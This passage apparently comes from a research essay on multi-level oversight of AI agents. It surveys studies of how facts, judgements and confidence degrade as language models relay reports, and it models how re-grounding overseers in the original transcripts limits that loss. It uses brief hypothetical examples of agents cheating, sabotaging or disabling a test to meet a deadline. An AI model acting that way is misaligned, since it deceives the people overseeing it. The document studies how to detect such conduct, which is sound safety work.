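Williamson's formula and the nested chain both require a figure for the loss per link. Researchers can measure this loss for language models by giving a model a text, passing its version to another model, and comparing the last version with the original, much as in the children's game of telephone.

### Repeated translation and rephrasing

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. The texts, each 100 to 200 words long, came from book summaries, film scripts and news articles. The main models were two small ones, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then split each English version into separate claims and checked how many of them the original supported.

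In one news item, a lorry driver was fined because his load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten translations into Thai and back, the item described a bus being fined $50,000 because a large rock fell off it. After 100, it described a small car receiving $50,000 in compensation.

On news articles, Llama lost accuracy four to five times as fast when translating through Thai as through French, and only slightly faster through German and Dutch than through French. Mistral did worse than Llama in every language. Accuracy fell fastest in chains that used four languages in each round and picked a model at random for each translation. After ten rounds of this, the original supported only 5.4% of the claims in the final text.

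Mohamed and colleagues conclude that adding languages speeds up the distortion, which is true per round. But each round with more languages contained five translations, while a chain that used only French and Thai had three per round and was at 6.3% after ten rounds. The figures therefore don't show that each translation did more damage when there were more languages.

The rate of loss slowed along the chain. Accuracy fell to 5.4% over the first 50 translations, an average loss of 5.7% of the remaining accuracy each time. Over the next 450 translations it fell only to 4%, an average loss of less than 0.1% each time.

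Lowering the temperature and using a stricter prompt both reduced the damage in tests on 30 news articles. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. With it close to zero, accuracy slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady.

Overseers are more likely to reword a report than to translate it. Accuracy also declined when the models rephrased English articles instead of translating them, and a mixture of three models did worse than any one of them. None of these scores can serve as the fidelity f, because they account for invented claims but not missing ones. A report reduced to a single true sentence would score 100%.

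### Twelve facts over six hops

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, counted the facts that survived as models relayed a message. Each test started with a brief containing 12 invented facts about a task such as a software migration, including who owned the ticket, which port to change and what was forbidden. The first model rewrote the brief in a set format. Each later model saw only the previous message and had to reissue it in full. Each chain had six rewrites, which Zeng calls hops.

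A separate call to a strong model then tried to answer 12 questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts. The same model graded every chain, so a weak grader's mistakes were not counted as a weak relay's losses.

Zeng compared five formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes exactly as they were
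- JSON, a standard way of writing data in labelled fields, here with the same six labels every time
- triples, which are lines giving a subject, a relation and an object
- key–value lines, in which each fact gets its own label

The strong relay, DeepSeek-v4-flash, kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format after six hops. With the precision instruction, it kept all 1,200 facts from 100 briefs, which implies a loss per hop below about 0.04% if facts are lost independently. Key–value lines did worst, losing 2.7 percentage points, all on the first hop. Only free prose lost more facts after that, and the further loss was just 0.4 points over five hops.

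When each model had to analyse which part of the brief was most urgent as well as relay it, messages became 24–53% longer, but the share of facts kept after six hops changed by less than two percentage points.

The weak relay was Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The share of facts it kept after six hops ranged from 61% with triples to 82% with prose and the precision instruction. The next table uses Zeng's second measure, whether the exact wording of a fact still appears in the message. This measure needs no grader, and it starts at exactly 100% because every brief contains the wording of all 12 facts. The last three columns are calculated from Zeng's figures.

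| Format, weak relay | Kept after one hop | Kept after six hops | Loss on first hop | Loss per later hop | Constant loss with the same final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose with precision instruction | 94.7% | 81.5% | 5.3% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Free prose | 87.3% | 70.7% | 12.7% | 4.1% | 5.6% |
| JSON with fixed labels | 84.2% | 80.0% | 15.8% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| Triples | 83.0% | 64.5% | 17.0% | 4.9% | 7.0% |
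| Key–value lines | 72.5% | 59.3% | 27.5% | 3.9% | 8.3% |

A weak model has trouble sorting a page of prose into a rigid scheme, so the structured formats lose a lot of information on the first hop. Once the facts are in JSON, though, few are lost after that. Zeng attributes this to each fact having a fixed place in the message, so the next model can copy it into the same field without reorganising the message.

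Measured by the grader's questions, key–value lines and JSON lost about the same amount on the first hop. Over the remaining hops, key–value lines lost 14.2 points and JSON lost 4.7, so structure alone doesn't prevent drift. But Zeng tested only one format with fixed labels, and JSON may have drifted less partly because models have seen a great deal of it in training.

In three of the formats, the weak relay scored 3 to 5 points lower on the questions than on exact wording. This suggests that it sometimes kept a name or a number but attached it to the wrong thing, which in an oversight report could mean blaming the wrong agent.

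### A wrong name in the message

Zeng also looked at what happens to an error already in the message. A program replaced the task owner's name with another plausible name after the third hop of the weak relay's chains. Each chain then continued in two versions, one with the true name and one with the false name.

The false name was still there three hops later in 83–100% of chains, depending on the format. The true name survived in 86–100% of the unaltered versions, so the relays passed on true and false names at about the same rate. Zeng found no sign that the false name damaged the other 11 facts, though the test on free prose could have missed a loss of up to 13 points.

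As Zeng acknowledges, no relay could have corrected this error, because nothing else in the brief identified the owner. A report whose conclusion contradicts its own details would be a fairer test of whether relays correct errors.

### Turning the results into a loss per link

A single constant rate describes these chains badly. For the weak relay with JSON, a constant loss of 3.7% per hop gives the right total after six hops. But it predicts that 96% of the facts survive the first hop, when only 84% did. It also goes wrong for longer chains. After 20 hops it would leave 48% of the facts, whereas a loss of 15.8% on the first hop and 1.0% on each later one would leave 69%. (Zeng did not test chains that long, and the later rate might change too.)

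In a chain of overseers, Zeng's first hop corresponds to the first overseer writing up what they have read, which someone has to do however many levels there are. Only the later hops correspond to links, so only they matter for choosing a depth. Over those hops, f is about 0.99 for the weak relay with JSON and 0.95 to 0.97 with the other formats. For the strong relay, it is at least 0.999 in all five formats.

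With the example firm's costs, Williamson's formula gives a best depth of about 14 levels for a loss of 3.7% per hand-over and about 48 for a loss of 1.0%. In the nested-chain example, the best number of steps would be nine with either a 0.1% loss or no loss. If the only task is to copy a list of facts, a strong model loses too little at each hand-over to limit the depth of most hierarchies.

Few overseers have such an easy task, and even strong models lose much more when they have to transform a document at each stage. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found that GPT-5.4's documents were 94% intact after two edits and 72% intact after 20. An overseer who reads fifty reports and writes one page also has to leave things out.

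### How the instruction changes the loss

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) told Gemini 3 Flash to share "the important parts" of a message, rather than a complete copy, with the next AI agent, and repeated this for 100 hops. The message was a 195-word news article about library renovations, and they had marked 26 details in it.

On average, fewer than nine details survived, in a text of about 50 words. Almost all the loss happened in the first 20 hops, when each hop lost an average of about 5% of the remaining details. Had that rate continued, probably no details would have survived 100 hops. Instead, the text settled into a version so short that little in it prompted the model to cut more.

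The models kept the name of the city every time, but they dropped criticisms of the plan and hedges such as "likely to increase" fastest, losing half of them after one relay. People who read the final versions rated them more credible and polished than the originals, yet remembered fewer facts. A manager at the top of such a chain might not know how much was missing.

The wording of the instruction can change how much a model loses, even when the task stays the same. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a review of social simulations with language models, replicated a 2025 telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass on a message "as accurately as possible". When the replication dropped that phrase, the messages drifted from the original significantly faster.

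A third group of agents were told to be as inaccurate as possible, and the replication found no significant difference between them and the agents given no instruction about accuracy. This is weak evidence that the two groups behaved alike, because the p-value was 0.079 and a larger test might have found a difference. The measure was also coarse, because it scored only how similar two texts were in overall meaning. In Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains, such a score was still 0.78 out of 1 after two thirds of the details were lost.

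Zeng's comparison of the two kinds of prose is easier to interpret. Adding a one-sentence request for precision raised the share of facts that the weak relay kept after six hops from 71% to 82%. An f measured under one instruction therefore shouldn't be used in a formula for a system that uses a different instruction.

Better instructions may not help when the writer doesn't yet know what matters. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, put agents into small invented worlds with hidden rules. In one setup, one agent played eight times and remembered everything. In another, eight agents played once each, and each left the next a note of up to 300 characters. Every world's rules fit in 300 characters, so the limit alone did not prevent a complete note.

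All six models learned less when a chain of agents passed notes than when one agent played alone. Between 19% and 48% of what a model gained from remembering its history was lost in the notes. Agents who inherited the full record did as well as the one who played alone, so changing the agent did not cause the loss. Most of it came from basing each note on the previous one. Asking the writers to record their evidence, or to keep a structured list of what they had confirmed and ruled out, changed little.

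An observation that means nothing after one game may reveal a rule when combined with observations from three others, but by then an earlier writer has left it out. Overseers looking for patterns across many transcripts, such as click fraud, face the same problem, because the first overseer has no reason to mention a single click.

### Relaying a judgement

*Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades* (Fernandez, 2026) is the closest test of relaying verdicts rather than facts or rules. It used a chain of three agents. A collector read a political claim and wrote a neutral report on it. An evaluator read only that report and wrote a critical assessment. A decider read only the assessment and chose one of six labels, from "pants-fire" (a blatant lie) to "true".

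The decider mostly chose labels near the middle. In a test on 500 claims, 100 for each of five labels, it called 63% "half-true" and 29% "barely-true". Five equally common labels carry 2.3 bits of information about a claim, but the decider's answers were so concentrated that its label could carry at most 1.4 bits. A single model that judged the claims directly gave more varied answers, though not necessarily more accurate ones.

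Fernandez tried to find out which stage was responsible. A program turned each text into a point in a space where texts with similar meanings lie close together. Fernandez then found the average point for each true label and measured how far apart these averages were. The distance hardly changed after the collector's report but fell by 10.3% after the evaluator's assessment. It fell by 28.2% in a similar test on film reviews and by 9.1% in one on emergency patients. (An earlier version of the paper gave 41.7% for the political claims, because the prompts were in Italian and the claims in English.)

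These percentages are not a reliable measure of the loss per link. The averages of small groups of texts differ partly by chance, and chance seems to explain most of the distance here. With 100 claims per label, the distance before the evaluator was about 0.14. In another experiment, with ten claims per label, it was about 0.43 when the evaluator changed little. If the distances were due only to chance, groups one-tenth the size would make them 3.2 times as large, which is close to the observed difference. The drop in distance after the evaluator may therefore mean only that the evaluator wrote about every claim in the same style.

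Another of Fernandez's tests shows that greater distance doesn't guarantee a better verdict. When the evaluator looked for reasons to believe each claim, the distance rose by 45%, while the decider's labels shifted towards "mostly-true" and "true".

The evaluator's instructions substantially changed the final labels. Given the same mix of claims, a critical evaluator produced "barely-true" and "half-true", while one that looked for credibility produced "mostly-true". In an oversight chain, an intermediate level with a similar slant could change what the manager believes about an agent without adding any evidence.

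### Doubt and severity

A manager who receives twenty reports has to decide which to investigate first, so the reports need to convey how serious each finding is and how sure the overseer was. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, argue that agents usually pass on a decision without their doubts about it, so the next agent trusts it too much. There is little evidence on whether doubts are preserved when the message does include them, but what exists isn't encouraging.

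Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions' confidence initially ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After language models had relayed them 100 times, all of them were close to 4.4, and the gap between the most and least confident had shrunk by 87.5%. At a constant rate, the gap would shrink by about 2% with each relay. If this also happened to reports on AI agents, a report of near-certain sabotage and a report of a vague suspicion would end up sounding about equally confident.

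Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, found that repeated rewriting makes text sound more certain. They had models paraphrase sentences from radiology reports, half of which were chosen because they contained hedges. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the sentences sound more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. With sentences from scientific papers, most of the change happened in the first paraphrase, as it did with Zeng's structured formats.

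Larger models had the same tendency. When Belem and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 paraphrase medical sentences once, rather than in a chain, the models raised the certainty of 16% and 17% of them, respectively. Models told to preserve the meaning, add nothing and keep the original level of certainty still changed the certainty of 40% of the scientific sentences, down from 51%. With these instructions, they lowered certainty about as often as they raised it, which removes the bias, but a manager would still be unsure which reports to trust.

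There is even less evidence on severity. The closest is Fernandez's test on 50 invented emergency cases with two hand-overs, where the decider had to rate urgency from 1 to 5 and gave most patients a 3. A test for oversight would give current frontier models findings with a known severity and a known degree of doubt, pass them through several levels of summaries, and compare the severity and doubt in the last report with the originals. Until someone runs that test, the 0.999 from Zeng's strong relay applies to names, numbers and deadlines, and there is no comparable figure for judgements such as "probably deliberate, and serious if so".

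## Pipelines that let a later stage see the source again

Strong models can copy a list of facts through several hand-overs almost perfectly, but overseers usually condense a transcript, judge it or turn it into a score, and the next overseer has only what they kept. A developer can avoid this dependence by re-grounding a later stage, which means showing it the original material as well as the previous stage's message.

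### Five stages with nothing new to read

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, treat a group of AI agents as a network that turns evidence into a decision. The March 2026 version proves that a network without new evidence cannot beat one decision maker who has the same information, because that decision maker could carry out every agent's part alone and reach any decision the network can. This extends the logic of the data processing inequality from messages to decisions. The proof assumes that the decision maker uses the evidence perfectly, which a manager with a thousand transcripts cannot do.

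In a plain chain, the losses add up. Let π₀ be the probabilities that a perfect reader of the original would give to the possible answers, and πₖ the probabilities that a perfect reader of the message would give after k links. If decision makers score the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true answer, the expected loss over L links is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\left[D(\pi_{k-1}\,\|\,\pi_k)\right]$$

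Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative, so no later link can cancel an earlier loss.

Ao and colleagues tested such chains on 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. GPT-4.1 mini answered 90.7% correctly on its own. In the chains, the first agent read the question and its four options and wrote two or three paragraphs of analysis without answering. Each later agent read only the previous message, and the last one chose a letter. Accuracy was 41.2% with two stages and 43.5% with three. With five, it was 22.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

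Most of this loss came at the first hand-over, which kept only about a quarter of the model's advantage over guessing. If every hand-over had kept the same fraction, three stages would have scored 29%.

Accuracy probably fell from 90.7% to 22.5% because the first agent was told to report what the question was about and which fields of knowledge were relevant, but was not told to include the options. A later agent that has never seen the options cannot know which letter belongs to which answer. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) excluded MMLU from its results because a condensing stage had dropped the options. The fall is therefore a poor estimate of how much each extra level lowers accuracy.

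Changing the message format from prose to a probability for each option raised a three-stage chain's score from 58.1% to 75.2% on 50 of the questions. With probabilities, the first agent in effect answers the question, and the others only have to preserve the answer.

Ao and colleagues also tested the effect of giving agents new evidence. On questions about 200 invented entities, a single agent scored 24.3% without a lookup tool and 82.7% with one. On MMLU, where the model already knew most of the answers, two specialists with different search tools and a third agent that combined their reports scored 89.8%, no better than the model alone.

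### The cost of hiding the original

Bu and colleagues measured how much accuracy a pipeline loses when its later stages cannot see the original problem. In their main pipeline, the first of four stages lists the quantities in a mathematics problem and what must be found, and the later stages work towards the answer. Each later stage reads only the previous message in the strict version, and also reads the original problem in the full version. Both versions use the same model, stages, instructions and limit on output length. They call the difference in accuracy the decomposition tax.

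They ran 21 open-weight models, with 1 to 24 billion parameters, on 200 problems from each of two sets, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems that each of four models solved, with the largest loss first. In the last column, the model solves the whole problem in a single call.

| Model | Strict pipeline | Full pipeline | Loss in points | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
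| gemma-3-12B | 15.0 | 55.5 | 40.5 | 79.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0 | 82.0 | 37.0 | 86.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5 | 78.0 | 22.5 | 81.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5 | 65.5 | 10.0 | 71.0 |

Of the 20 models compared in this pipeline, 17 had a statistically clear loss on MATH-500 and 16 had one on GSM-Hard. Where a single call clearly beat the strict pipeline, re-grounding typically recovered 63% of the gap. Even the full version of the main pipeline scored 12 points below a single call on average, so these results favour a single stage when one model can read and solve the whole problem.

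The benefit didn't come from longer prompts. In a placebo test on GSM-Hard, Bu and colleagues blanked out every word of the problem, or every word but one. The blanked text added at least 60% as many tokens as the full problem, but accuracy was 0.5 to 1 point lower than with no added text. Showing half the words recovered almost none of the loss, and showing three quarters recovered 15% to 40% of it. An overseer who gets an excerpt may therefore gain much less than its length suggests, although a careful person would choose a better excerpt than a program that blanks out words.

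Pipelines lost an average of 15.2 points when a stage condensed the problem and 3.9 when it preserved the relationships between quantities. But the condensing stages also wrote lists, while the preserving ones wrote prose. Bu and colleagues separated the effect of condensing from the effect of format for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, and the table gives the loss in points.

| What the stage keeps | Written as prose | Written as a list |
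|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Suppose Ana has three more than twice as many books as Ben, who has 14. A list of the quantities in this problem might contain 3, 2 and 14 without showing any later stage how to use the 2. When Bu and colleagues told the list-writing stage to include "every relationship stated between them", the loss shrank for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard.

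An oversight report can lose the connections between events in the same way. The entries "disabled a test", "missed a deadline" and "told the user" don't show whether the agent disabled the test because of the deadline, or whether it told the user before or after disabling it. In Zeng's relay experiment, fixed labels helped a weak model copy facts, but a form without a field for how events are connected could still mislead the next overseer.

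A stage that transforms a message can also mislead the next stage. In Fernandez's chain, the agent that labelled political claims never saw the claims themselves. Its most common label was "half-true" when the preceding evaluator weighed both sides, and "pants-fire" when the evaluator gave a score from 1 to 10. Without an evaluator, the most common label was "false". An agent with access to the claim could at least compare the claim with the evaluation, though Fernandez did not test whether this would help.

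The 40.5-point loss is probably close to a worst case. Both sets of problems are mathematical, and the loss was smaller in all four cases in a small comparison on a non-mathematical task. The strict version also hides every earlier message except the last, while popular software for building multi-agent systems usually passes on more.

### Where to show the source again

If only one stage can see the original again, it should be a stage after the lossy hand-over. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline in which the second stage condensed the problem and the third solved it. Showing the original to the third stage worked better than showing it to the second for all seven models, on both sets of problems. With gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, showing it to only the third stage recovered 23.5 of the 25 points recovered by showing it to every stage.

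Showing the problem only to the second stage lowered that model's accuracy by 2.5 points. On MATH-500, all seven models did slightly worse this way than with no re-grounding. The second stage saw the whole problem, but its instruction still made it leave out what the third stage needed.

The third stage's benefit depended on where the loss occurred, not only on the fact that this stage did the solving. When Bu and colleagues moved the lossy hand-over to the start of the pipeline, the second and third stages benefited about equally.

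The overseer who makes the decision should therefore be able to open the transcript. If the transcript goes to a middle level that must still report in half a page, the manager gets only that half page. Skip-level reporting, as in the reduced tree, removes some hand-overs, but the manager still receives only a report.

Bu and colleagues also tried to predict which stages would lose accuracy without the original. They expected losses in stages told to write down only a calculation, but not in stages free to reason step by step, which might work out what was missing. They fixed their predictions before running the decisive tests. Four of the predictions could distinguish their rule from a simpler one based only on what the previous stage kept. Three of those failed, and the fourth could not be scored.

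In one of these tests, both kinds of stage received equally condensed lists. For gemma-3-12B, showing the problem to the stage that could reason raised accuracy by 46 points, while showing it to the other stage raised accuracy by 9. The reasoning stage also did most of the solving, so the larger gain could come from its freedom to reason or from the importance of its work. In either case, telling an overseer to think carefully doesn't replace the missing transcript. No reliable rule predicts which levels need the source, so a developer has to find out by giving it back to one level at a time.

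### Repairing an earlier stage's error

A message can be wrong as well as incomplete. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this case in a companion study, *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first stage's message, then showed the original problem to between zero and three of the later stages, starting with the one that received the faulty message. The table gives the percentage of 120 GSM-Hard problems that Qwen3-14B solved.

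| Later stages that see the problem | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the planted error | 56.7 | 70.0 | 86.7 | 86.7 |
| With the planted error | 20.8 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

Letting all three stages see the original problem again raised accuracy after the error by 23 to 39 points in all four models tested. Bu and colleagues attribute this to re-derivability, the extent to which a stage can rebuild what it needs from the original problem.

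With Qwen3-14B, re-grounding the first of these stages added only 60 tokens per problem to a pipeline that used about 918. Re-grounding a second stage was still useful, since it raised accuracy by 6.7 points with the error and 16.7 points without it. Bu and colleagues conclude that re-grounding more than one stage brought no further benefit, which is true on their main measure, accuracy with the error divided by accuracy without it.

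Passing on every earlier message is not a substitute for the original, because those messages include the error. When all later stages could see the problem, adding the full message history made no detectable difference for three models and lowered the fourth's score by 7.5 points.

Bu and colleagues also added an inspector, a stage that reviews the other stages' work. After a planted error, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher when the inspector could see the problem than when it couldn't. An inspector that couldn't see the problem changed no outcomes for the two Qwen models, and it lowered accuracy for the other two models by 19 and 13 points when there was no planted error. These tests were exploratory, but the differences are large. They suggest that an extra level that checks only the report can do more harm than good.

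The idea of re-derivability comes from research on AI memory. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) gave models short notes about earlier work that contained a mistake. For example, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, but the earlier work put the pens at $27 and the total at $55. If the note keeps only the total, telling the model that the cost of the pens was wrong doesn't help, because the model has nothing to recalculate from. If the note lists the items and prices, the model can find the right total of $46. Padding the total-only note to at least the length of the itemized one did not help.

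A stronger reader doesn't solve this problem if the note contains none of the source. Kwon found that stronger models had the largest advantage when part of the source survived, and no advantage when all of it survived or all of it was lost. Replacing the manager's assistant with a better model may therefore achieve little if the reports it receives contain only verdicts.

Kwon also found that a note with only the wrong conclusion could be worse than an empty one. Four of eight models confidently repeated the wrong value but declined to answer when the note was empty. The others usually declined in both cases, but when a required field gave them no way to abstain, they gave the wrong value 72% to 100% of the time. A report form for overseers should therefore allow "cannot tell" and reserve some space for the evidence behind the verdict.

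### Why losses need not accumulate

The data processing inequality applies when a stage learns about the original only through the previous message. Re-grounding removes that condition. Let X be whether an agent cheated, S its transcript and M the latest report. An overseer who reads both has

$$I(X; S, M) \ge I(X; S)$$

bits of information about X, however many lossy links the report has crossed. If the report came entirely from the transcript, the two sides are equal, so the report's main use is to show the overseer where to look.

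A simple model shows the effect on depth. Let q be the share of findings in a report, f the share that survive one link, and r the probability that the next overseer restores a missing finding after rereading the transcript. The next report then contains a share

$$q' = fq + r\,(1-fq)$$

Without re-grounding, r is zero and the share shrinks towards nothing as links are added. With any positive r, it approaches a plateau:

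$$q^* = \frac{r}{1-f(1-r)}$$

The table shows the share of findings left when f is 0.9 and the first report is complete. These are calculations from the formula, not experimental results.

| Chance of restoring a missing finding | 1 link | 5 links | 10 links | 20 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (no re-grounding) | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 10% | 91% | 69% | 58% | 53% |
| 50% | 95% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
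| Half the findings always restored, half never | 95% | 80% | 67% | 56% |

Even a 10% chance of restoring each missing finding is enough to keep more than half of all findings in the report, however long the chain is. In the last row, all the later overseers have the same blind spot. They still restore half of the missing findings on average, as in the row above, but the findings they cannot recognise disappear as fast as they would without re-grounding.

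Whether another level helps depends on how good the first reading was. With r = 0.5 and independent errors, the share of misconduct found levels off at 91% as levels are added. If the first overseer finds 70%, a second level raises the share to 82%, a third to 87% and a fourth to 89%. If the first finds 95%, a second level lowers the share to 93%. The model somewhat exaggerates the benefit of rereading because it assumes that rereading never adds a false alarm.

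### The cost of rereading

In the strict and full pipelines of *The Decomposition Tax*, re-grounding increased the number of tokens by a median of only 17%. But the source being reread was a mathematics problem, which is usually a few sentences long, while METR's agents had to read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. If three further levels had reread everything at the same price, METR's investigation would have cost about $1.6 million instead of about $400,000, and no human manager could read that much.

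Overseers therefore have to choose what to reread. They can catch false alarms and exaggerated findings with little rereading by opening only the interactions that a report cites, as in Anthropic's system for monitoring computer use. But this doesn't help when the first summary left out the misconduct, because the reviewer has no reason to open that interaction.

Random checks can find such omissions, but they have to cover a large share of the transcripts. Suppose each level rereads a random 5% of transcripts and recognises a missing finding half the time. Then r is 2.5%, and with f = 0.9 the plateau is 20% instead of 91%.

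A later version of Ao and colleagues' paper, posted in November 2026, examines how short reports should guide rereading. In one example, a service centre can handle all but one of its appointments and needs an outside provider for the remaining one. A specialist checks each appointment and can report either whether one particular provider is free or whether any provider is free. The first kind of report sometimes completes the plan immediately. The second kind doesn't name a provider but shows which record to open.

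Ao and colleagues analyse a case with 100 appointments, each with a 10% chance of having a free provider, who is equally likely to be any of 100 people. Reports on whether one named provider is free complete the plan immediately about 10% of the time, but the centre then has to open an average of nine records, and up to 100. With reports on whether any provider is free, it never has to open more than one. They also prove that for a broad class of such problems, the best design uses only these two types of report, sometimes giving different instructions to identical specialists.

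An overseer with room for one line might likewise do better to write "something in this transcript needs a look" than to answer one specific question, if the next overseer can open the transcript. But Ao and colleagues assume that all reports are accurate, and an AI overseer that misses the misconduct would not flag the transcript.

They also distinguish errors caused by missing information from errors caused by poor use of the information available. Reviewing the same reports again can reduce only the second kind, while opening a record can reduce the first. The decision maker can safely stop reading once the same decision would be right in every situation consistent with the reports. For instance, a manager who would suspend an agent whether it disabled one test or five doesn't need to reread the transcript to find out which.

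### Sources that the overseer cannot use

Re-grounding helps only if the overseer can understand the source. An overseer who cannot follow an agent's code will recover almost none of the missing findings from it, so r is close to zero and losses accumulate as before. Under Kwon's definition, a source counts as a basis for working out an answer only if the particular reader can carry out the steps.

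The companion study shows the effect of a model's limited ability. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest of the four models at GSM-Hard, solved only 52% of the problems in a single call. After a planted error, it solved 37% even when all three later stages could see the problem.

An overseer that can see the source and is able to check it may still miss errors if it relies too much on the report. On a grid-navigation task, Phi-4's pipeline was always right without a planted error but right only 6% of the time with one, even when every later stage could see the original task. On GSM-Hard, replacing the faulty message with meaningless text of the same length raised Phi-4's accuracy by 24 points, so the message was reducing accuracy even though the model could see the problem. The same replacement lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 19 points, so the effect depends on the model. An overseer like Phi-4 may do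 better if it judges the transcript before reading the report from the level below, though Bu and colleagues did not test that order.

When an agent's work is too difficult for any available overseer to follow, rereading it more times adds little. To be useful, a level would have to provide evidence that the overseer can interpret, for example by running the agent's code on cases where the correct result is already known.
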